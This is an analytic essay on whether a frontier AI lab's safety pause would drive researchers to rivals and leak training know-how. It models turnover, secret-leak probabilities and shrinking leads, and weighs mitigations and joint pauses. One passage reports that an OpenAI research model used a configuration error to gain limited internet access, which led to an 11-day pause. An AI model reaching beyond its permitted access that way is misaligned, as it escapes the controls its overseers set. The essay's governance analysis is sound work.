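Zeki's ratios differ widely between labs partly because some labs are growing much faster. OpenAI hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, a gain of 4.7 people per departure. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year, so about 21 people (97 divided by 4.7) would leave in a year for every 100 at the start of it. The same calculation for Anthropic, which has grown by 152% a year, gives about seven. These results are rough, because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022 while the ratios are for 2025, but they are reasonably close to SignalFire's 18% and 11%.

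DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio can fall because more people are leaving, because the lab is hiring fewer, or both. A lab that paused would probably find it harder to recruit, so its ratio could drop sharply even if nobody left because of the pause.

Normal turnover can easily look like an exodus, as it did on the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have left, which Nolan describes as heavy losses. Over five years that is about 11% a year, almost exactly DeepMind's normal rate in SignalFire's data. The losses were more conspicuous because several of the best-known authors left within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026.

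### Where leavers go

According to Zeki, 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. There is no equally detailed breakdown for the other labs. SignalFire found in 2025 that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and almost 11 moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who did the reverse. These ratios do not show how many people moved.

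Others start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. A start-up usually lacks the computing power to use everything its founders know, but the founders may not stay. Lilian Weng co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines and left it in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that she was returning to OpenAI within days.

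AI workers have also become more likely to join companies that already attract many of them. Li and colleagues found that the top tenth of companies by number of AI recruits hired 73% of those who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. If that pattern has continued, people who left a paused lab would probably join its strongest competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

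OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the pause lasted 11 days.

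Neither company appears to have published departure figures for these weeks, and nobody outside seems to have measured whether departures rose. Press reports describe many people leaving OpenAI, but the wave began before the pauses. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 senior departures between April and mid-July. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) reported that two commercial executives followed in the second week of August.

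More people left after the September pause. In October OpenAI's head of computing, Sachin Katti, announced that he was leaving to start something new, and India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) adds that a safety lead had resigned. In November the physicist Yin Xi left to explore new directions, about five months after reports that he was joining. Another researcher, Wang Ruochen, reportedly returned to China, according to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026). OpenAI was also changing its strategy and preparing to go public, either of which could have led people to leave.

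Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, denied in August that the departures were unusual and said that people watch OpenAI more closely than other companies (정 (2026), in *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나*). He had an interest in saying so, but press coverage can mislead. Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026), an automated and unchecked tally of news reports, lists only 20 direct moves between eight labs from January to the start of September. The press reports it when a Nobel laureate changes jobs, but rarely when an ordinary engineer does. The tally's headline suggests that OpenAI lost people in August, the month of its first pause, but DeepMind lost five in June without pausing anything.

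Even with complete records, a lab could learn little about how an 11-day pause affects departures. A lab with 1,000 researchers and 20% turnover loses about six of them in 11 days. If a pause raised that rate by half, the lab would lose about nine. But random variation alone would produce nine or more departures in about 15% of such periods, so the lab could not be confident that the pause caused the increase. If the higher rate lasted a year, the lab would lose 300 researchers instead of 200, a difference it could easily detect.

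A short pause also gives people little reason to leave. OpenAI's researchers could reasonably expect training to resume soon, and the company still had software flaws to find and fix. Few people could negotiate a new job in 11 days.

A researcher facing a year without new models would have much more to lose. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a lab this dependent on new models released nothing for a year, its revenue and the value of its employees' shares would probably fall. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly because of frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A long pause could create all of these problems at once. Some employees might then leave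 because others had.

The departure rate might also fall later in the pause, once the people most eager to train large models had left. So it would be wrong to estimate a year's departures by multiplying the number in 11 days by 33.

### Who would leave and who would stay

Some researchers leave when they cannot get the computing power they want. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* cites people close to him who said the company had repeatedly refused his requests for more computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he told colleagues he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. But OpenAI had not paused when he left. It was putting its chips into its main models, while Tworek wanted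 to try a different approach.

OpenAI's decision to close its video generator, Sora, in March 2026 is a closer comparison, because it ended a whole line of work. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced his resignation on 17 April, as did Kevin Weil, whose science division OpenAI was merging into other teams (The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026)). However, these changes were permanent, whereas researchers would have their old work to return to after a pause. The resignations of two leaders also do not show how many of their staff left.

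A pause might encourage researchers who favour caution to stay at a lab or join it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that his employees were staying even though he refused to match Meta's offers, according to OODA Loop. This suggests that money alone does not decide where people work. But Amodei had good reason to present his staff as loyal, and they were staying at a lab that was growing quickly and training frontier models.

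A paused lab might attract people like the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, who had pushed for more cooperation between companies on safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Others may not want to work at any frontier lab. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July after almost nine years, said he could pursue AI safety from outside such a lab.

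New hires would not undo the leak of know-how. If 50 pretraining engineers left for rivals and 50 safety researchers joined, the lab's headcount would be unchanged, but the rivals would still have gained 50 people who knew its training methods. Excess departures are therefore most worrying among staff who know those methods, and public data does not separate them from other staff.

The largest threatened departure from a frontier lab came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the board resigned. The letter shows that almost an entire staff can threaten to leave within days if another company with enough chips will hire everyone.

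In November 2023, most OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, so the letter does not show how many would have gone. Employees may have signed because of pressure from colleagues or because the dispute threatened a planned sale of their shares, neither of which had to do with a pause. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued their work there with far less legal risk than at an ordinary competitor. If researchers made the same threat over a pause, the lab might end the pause, and few of them would leave.

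The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, is weaker evidence about departures. Signing it may show that a researcher is worried about the pace of AI development, but not that she would stay at a lab that paused while its competitors carried on. Because people choose whether to sign, the number of signatures would also reveal little about colleagues who did not sign.

### A range for a year-long pause

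None of this evidence gives a firm estimate, so the table shows what different assumptions would mean for a lab with 1,000 researchers. It assumes that normal turnover is 15% a year, roughly midway between the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that 60% of leavers normally join competitors, as at DeepMind. That share rises in the more serious cases because someone who leaves to train large models needs an employer with enough chips.

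| Effect of the pause | Leave in the year | Excess departures | Join rivals | Extra people at rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 90 (60%) | 0 |
| Small | 180 | 30 | 108 (60%) | 18 |
| Moderate | 250 | 100 | 175 (70%) | 85 |
| Mass departure | 500 | 350 | 400 (80%) | 310 |

Both estimates are guesses, but the small effect seems plausible for a run-only pause with a fixed end date, and the moderate effect for a full pause, which stops the work of many more people. A mass departure would probably require a wealthy competitor to offer jobs to whole teams, as Microsoft did. A pause could also reduce departures if it persuaded more people to stay than to leave.

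In the moderate case, 250 researchers leave, but rivals get only 85 more than they would have without the pause. Counting every departure would exaggerate the pause's effect about threefold.

### The reasons that labs give

It is unclear whether any lab has publicly cited the loss of staff as a reason not to pause alone. Anthropic's known reasons are about competition. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, as one that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more capable before the necessary safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

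Anthropic took a similar position in the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors without similar limits, according to Yeni Şafak. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic is ruling out a unilateral slowdown and claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

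A company could hold all these views and still expect all its researchers to stay, since its competitors would keep improving their models even if they hired none of its staff. Anthropic may also worry that a pause would drive its staff to other labs, but its concern about competition is not evidence of that worry.

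## How much capability a pausing lab would hand to its rivals

A lab that pauses lets its competitors catch up, even if no one resigns. The online essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that researchers who left would probably also speed up any lab they joined that had not paused, because people who train frontier models have inside information and special skills. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) A lab that expected to lose many of these researchers would have a strong reason never to pause.

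The essay's author admits to knowing "approximately nothing about internal governance at AGI labs", and does not estimate how large the effect would be. The argument needs five premises:

1. A pause makes more researchers leave than would have left anyway.
2. The extra leavers join rival labs.
3. They know things that the rivals do not.
4. The rivals can use what they know.
5. The rivals would not soon have learned it anyway.

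The effect could be small even if each premise is largely true. Suppose a pause causes 100 extra departures and 70 of those people join rivals. If half of the 70 know something new to the rivals, and the rivals can use what half of that group knows, only about 18 of the 100 help the rivals.

### Objections and replies

A pause might not make many extra people leave. Researchers can sit out a few weeks without large training runs, and nobody has shown that the 2026 pauses increased departures. But a full pause lasting a year would take away the main work of the people competitors most want to hire. The essay adds that these researchers often have high status and long tenure, so they could persuade colleagues to leave with them.

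Some departing staff would start companies instead of joining rivals, but most of those who want to keep training large models would need another frontier lab's chips.

Rivals may already know most of what a leaver could tell them, since labs regularly hire from each other. Secrets also get out in other ways, including theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier companies have had research stolen, and considers many more undisclosed cases likely. But older knowledge has had the most time to spread, and few people outside a lab will know what it discovered in the weeks before it paused.

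Trade-secret law bars a rival from using much of what a recruit remembers, but the recruit's old lab could seldom prove that anyone had used it. Some methods would not suit the rival's data or hardware, though a general fact about a method can still help a rival that could not use the exact settings.

The premise about timing is the hardest to defend. The leading labs are usually only months apart, and a lab in a full pause learns nothing new about training while its rivals keep learning. Knowledge of what failed may stay valuable for longer, but for most other know-how, the advantage a departing employee can pass on shrinks as the pause goes on.

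### The chance that a secret gets out

Suppose a share k of a lab's researchers know a particular secret, and n researchers leave for rivals. If the leavers are a random sample, each has a 1 − k chance of not knowing the secret. The chance that none of them knows it is (1 − k)^n, so the chance that at least one takes it to a rival is 1 − (1 − k)^n.

If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 15% of them leave each year, and 60% of those who leave join rivals, the rivals gain about 30 people every four months. If a pause raised that to 50, they would gain about 20 more over the same period.

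| Share who know the secret | Number who know it | Chance it gets out if 30 leave | Chance if 50 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 50 | 79% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 25 | 53% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3% | 5% |

The 20 extra departures have almost no effect on the chance that a secret leaks if a fifth of the staff know it, because ordinary turnover spreads it anyway. They also have little effect if only one person knows the secret, since that person will probably stay. They matter most when about 2.5% of staff know the secret, and even then they raise the chance of a leak by only 19 percentage points.

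Even without a pause, ordinary turnover would send 90 people to rivals over a year. A secret that 5% of staff know would have a 99% chance of leaking in that time, so for secrets like this a pause mainly makes the leak happen sooner.

It is unclear how large k is at real labs. In *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI development up to 2027, Dean (2025) estimated that around 1,000 employees at a leading American lab had fairly broad access to algorithmic insights. He thought they could probably reproduce secrets from memory, and noted that this matters for poaching as well as spying. However, his threshold for access was low. He counted anyone who could see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes (about 3,000 words) of sensitive information from the past month, so the share of staff who know any one secret could be much smaller.

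Labs guard some secrets far more closely than others. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a lab may let only a select group of employees see some of the details that regulators would want. The number of people who know a secret could range from five to hundreds within the same lab.

Staff who know the latest methods are more likely than their colleagues to leave for a rival during a pause, because the pause stops their work and rivals most want to recruit them. Suppose 0.5% of staff know a secret and are three times as likely as their colleagues to leave for a rival. If 50 people leave, the chance that the secret gets out is about 53%, compared with 22% if the leavers were a random sample of staff.

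Colleagues also leave together. If the five people who know a secret would only ever leave as a group, the chance that it gets out falls from 22% to about 5%, because they would make one decision instead of five. But if they did leave, the rival would get everything the five of them knew.

Two other adjustments lower the estimate. Some people who know a secret will keep it. If half of them do, a secret that 5% of staff know has a 72% chance of getting out when 50 people leave, instead of 92%. The formula also gives the chance of a leak to at least one rival, which is higher than the chance for any particular rival. If the 50 leavers divided evenly among three labs, each lab would have only a 57% chance of hiring someone who knew the secret.

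### The frozen lead

A lab that fully pauses stops gaining know-how, so its lead shrinks. If it was six months ahead of a rival when the pause began, it is four months ahead two months later.

Suppose a lab leads its rival by L months when it pauses, and one of its employees joins the rival a months later and needs another u months to become useful there. By then the rival has advanced a + u months without her, so she can save it at most L − a − u months, or nothing if that is below zero.

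Suppose a pausing lab is six months ahead of a rival, and a researcher who leaves it joins the rival after two months and needs another two to become useful. She can then pass on about two months of progress. If better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of r each year, two months of progress cut it by a factor of r^(2/12), which is 1.2 if r is 3 and 1.35 if r is 6. A rival that would have spent $100 million on computing power for a model could then get the same result for roughly $74 million to $83 million.

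All of these inputs are assumptions. A recruit can tell her new colleagues what she remembers on her first day, and if they could use it immediately, up to four months of her old lab's lead could pass to the rival. But they would still have to test it and wait for a training run that could use it, so a two-month delay seems reasonable. The calculation also assumes that the old lab's whole lead can reach the rival, although any one leaver knows only part of it.

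A full pause also makes ordinary leavers less valuable to rivals. If the lab didn't pause and kept its six-month lead, anyone who left could bring a rival up to four months of progress, no matter when they left. During a pause, that maximum falls from four months for someone who arrives on the first day to zero for someone who arrives after four months. It averages about 1.3 months for people who arrive at a steady rate over the first six months.

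Departures to rivals would therefore have to triple before the leavers as a group brought more know-how than they would have without a pause. The comparison is crude, because two people who bring the same fact don't save a rival twice as much time. Still, a full pause could reduce the total useful know-how that leaks, even if it caused many more people to leave.

### Low, middle and high cases

The table combines the frozen lead with the chance that secrets leak, using assumed values for every input. It treats the lead as many equally valuable secrets, each known to 2.5% of staff.

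| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead when the pause begins | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Time until leavers arrive | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Further time until they are useful | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Most that they can pass on | Nothing | 2 months | 7 months |
| Value in computing power (r from 3 to 6) | None | 1.2–1.35 times | 1.9–2.8 times |
| Researchers who join rivals in four months, with no extra departures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
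| The same, with extra departures | 36 | 50 | 133 |
| Chance that a given secret gets out, with no extra departures | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| The same, with extra departures | 60% | 72% | 97% |
| Progress that the extra departures add | Nothing | 11 days | 3 months |
| Value of that in computing power | None | 1.03–1.06 times | 1.3–1.6 times |

In the middle case, rivals could gain at most two months of progress. They would expect to gain about 1.1 months from people who would have left anyway, and 1.4 months in total once the extra leavers are included. The pause itself adds only the difference, which is 11 days of progress, or 3–6% in computing power.

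The gain to rivals from departing staff would be small compared with the factor of about 3.9 they would gain on their own in six months at the field's average rates. A lab in the middle case should worry much more about its rivals' own progress than about the staff it loses to them.

The high case is more serious, but it assumes both a nine-month lead, which is long for a frontier lab, and a mass departure in which recruits become useful within two months of the start of the pause. The result depends heavily on the length of the lead. If the lead in the middle case were four months instead of six, departing staff would have nothing to pass on, however many left.

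### When the estimate is too low

In a run-only pause, the lab would continue its algorithmic research, so its lead would not freeze. If its methods improve as fast as its rivals', someone who leaves in any month can bring up to four months of progress, equivalent to multiplying computing power by 1.4 to 1.8. With the number of departures in the middle case, the pause would then account for about three weeks of rivals' progress instead of 11 days. The true figure would probably be lower, since the lab could not test its newest methods at full scale.

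The estimate also fails when each lab leads in a different area. Suppose two labs are level overall, but the first has data methods that make its training 1.4 times as efficient as the second's, and the second compensates with better reinforcement learning. Because the overall lead is zero, the formula implies that a data specialist who moved from the first lab to the second would bring nothing. But she could make the second lab's training up to 1.4 times as efficient, which would put it ahead of the first. The estimate should use the lead in the leaver's own field, which could be much longer than the gap between the labs' best models.

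A team that moved to a rival together would become useful sooner than its members would if they moved separately, and could reconstruct more of the recipe. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes such a move from OpenAI, whose former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in October 2024. Her co-founders included Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had led post-training for the model GPT-4o, the person who had led GPT-4o's optimisation, and John Schulman, an originator of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Together they had direct experience of most of the process that turned the pretrained network into a product.

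But they went to a new company, Thinking Machines. Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it would invest in the company and provide computing infrastructure. That was some 17 months after the company began, and much of what the founders knew about GPT-4o would have been out of date by then. A frontier lab that hired the same group could have put them to work on its models within weeks. If such a team needed only two weeks to become useful, the middle case would allow 3.5 months of progress to reach the rival instead of two months.

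The estimate leaves out the work that recruits do after they arrive, which may be worth more than anything they remember from their old lab. In the middle case, the contribution from this work should be modest on average. If 20 extra researchers split evenly among three rivals with 1,000 researchers each, they would add less than 1% to each rival's research staff. But a lab that lost its five best researchers to one competitor could reasonably worry more than that figure suggests.

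### Limiting who knows what

A lab can lower k by giving fewer people access to each method. If 50 people leave, cutting the share who know a secret from 5% to 0.5% reduces the chance that it leaks from 92% to 22%. A lab acting alone could not easily achieve so large a reduction any other way.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a lab would restrict access to its research at their five levels of security. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At the third, the lab divides its research into formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement and list of authorised people, and staff begin to notice the restrictions. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is particularly hard for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields. The fifth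 level also includes on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on sensitive methods.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that very strict security would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. If so, a lab that let fewer staff know each secret would also lose more staff. If 5% of staff know each secret and 50 people leave, the chance of a leak is about 92%. Cutting that share to 2.5% would leave the chance at about 92% if it also doubled departures to 100.

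The cost may fall as AI models do more of the research, since fewer people then need to know each method. Dean forecasts a scenario in which the leading American lab cuts the number of employees with access to its recent secrets to 200 during 2027, and to about 100 by the end of the year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open research question, and suggests that labs have probably neglected the security of these secrets more than that of model weights.

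Limits that began on the first day of the pause would come too late, because researchers can't forget what they already know and a lab in a full pause produces few new secrets to protect. A lab with a six-month lead would need the limits in place about six months earlier, while its staff were still discovering the methods that rivals lacked.

### Delaying departures

Garden leave increases a, the time until a leaver arrives at a rival. In the middle case, leavers who arrived after four months instead of two would have nothing left to pass on except skill and knowledge of failures. If each researcher cost the lab $1 million a year, four months of leave for 50 people would cost about $17 million. The $1 million figure is invented and would be far too low for the most sought-after staff, but the $17 million total is still small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

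Paid leave would be hard to enforce. Because California voids noncompetes, a lab there could offer it to a researcher but could not make her take it, and a competitor in a hurry could offer her more.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* proposes paid time off for unhappy staff during the pause, possibly for several years. This would lower n, because people who accepted would remain employees. One commenter replied that a lab would be spending its savings on idle staff while giving up its lead. The commenter also expected that experienced researchers would no longer be scarce once tens of thousands of new people had learned the work.

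Another commenter suggested paying staff mainly in cash, since shares in a lab that stopped capability research would lose much of their value. A lab could also buy back shares its employees already hold. Either step would remove one reason to leave, but the lab would need a lot of cash at a time when the pause would probably reduce its income.

### Keeping staff on other research

A lab could also lower n by giving researchers something else worth doing. In the discussion below the essay, one participant proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project to join if the lab paused. Another pointed out that software companies often move large groups between teams, and that people who run servers or clean data could continue much as before. Only a fairly small number of researchers would need entirely new work.

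*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, another online essay, suggests narrower AI, such as systems that drive cars or predict how proteins fold. It also proposes telling each new employee that the company plans to pause one day and that their shares might then fall sharply. People who joined on those terms would probably be less likely to leave in anger, although some of the best candidates might go elsewhere.

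If half of the 20 extra leavers in the middle case stayed, the chance that a given secret got out would fall from 72% to 64%. But their new work would have to be well away from training methods. If they spent the pause improving those methods, the lab's lead would not stay fixed, and anyone who did leave would take more know-how with them. Safety research does not always avoid this problem, since some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable.

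Advance notice has a similar drawback. The first essay recommends warning staff if a pause is likely within the next year, perhaps with an internal prediction market in which employees bet on whether one will happen. This would give them time to plan, but also to find another job. In the middle case, someone who joins a rival on the day the pause begins can pass on twice as much as someone who arrives two months later.

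### Pausing together

A joint pause reduces the number of leavers who reach a lab that can use what they know. Suppose 40 of the 50 leavers in the middle case would have gone to labs that join the pause. If all 40 stayed at their current labs, only ten leavers would reach a lab that was still training, and the chance that a given secret reached one would fall from 72% to 22%. If half of the 40 went to labs outside the pause, the chance would be 53%.

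Anthropic has said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Lawfare quotes the company's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wants. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an online reply, objects that this reasoning ignores many other effects a lone pause could have.

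A joint pause would be hard for labs to arrange and harder to keep. American antitrust law may forbid them to agree on one unless Congress authorises it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that every company and government would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a sufficiently powerful government. It adds that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

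A partial agreement would also change which labs gained from departing staff. Labs outside the agreement would probably be further behind, so each recruit could save them more time. Under the middle case's delays, a lab 12 months behind could gain up to eight months, equivalent to having 2.1 to 3.3 times as much computing power, if it had the chips and engineers to use what it learned.
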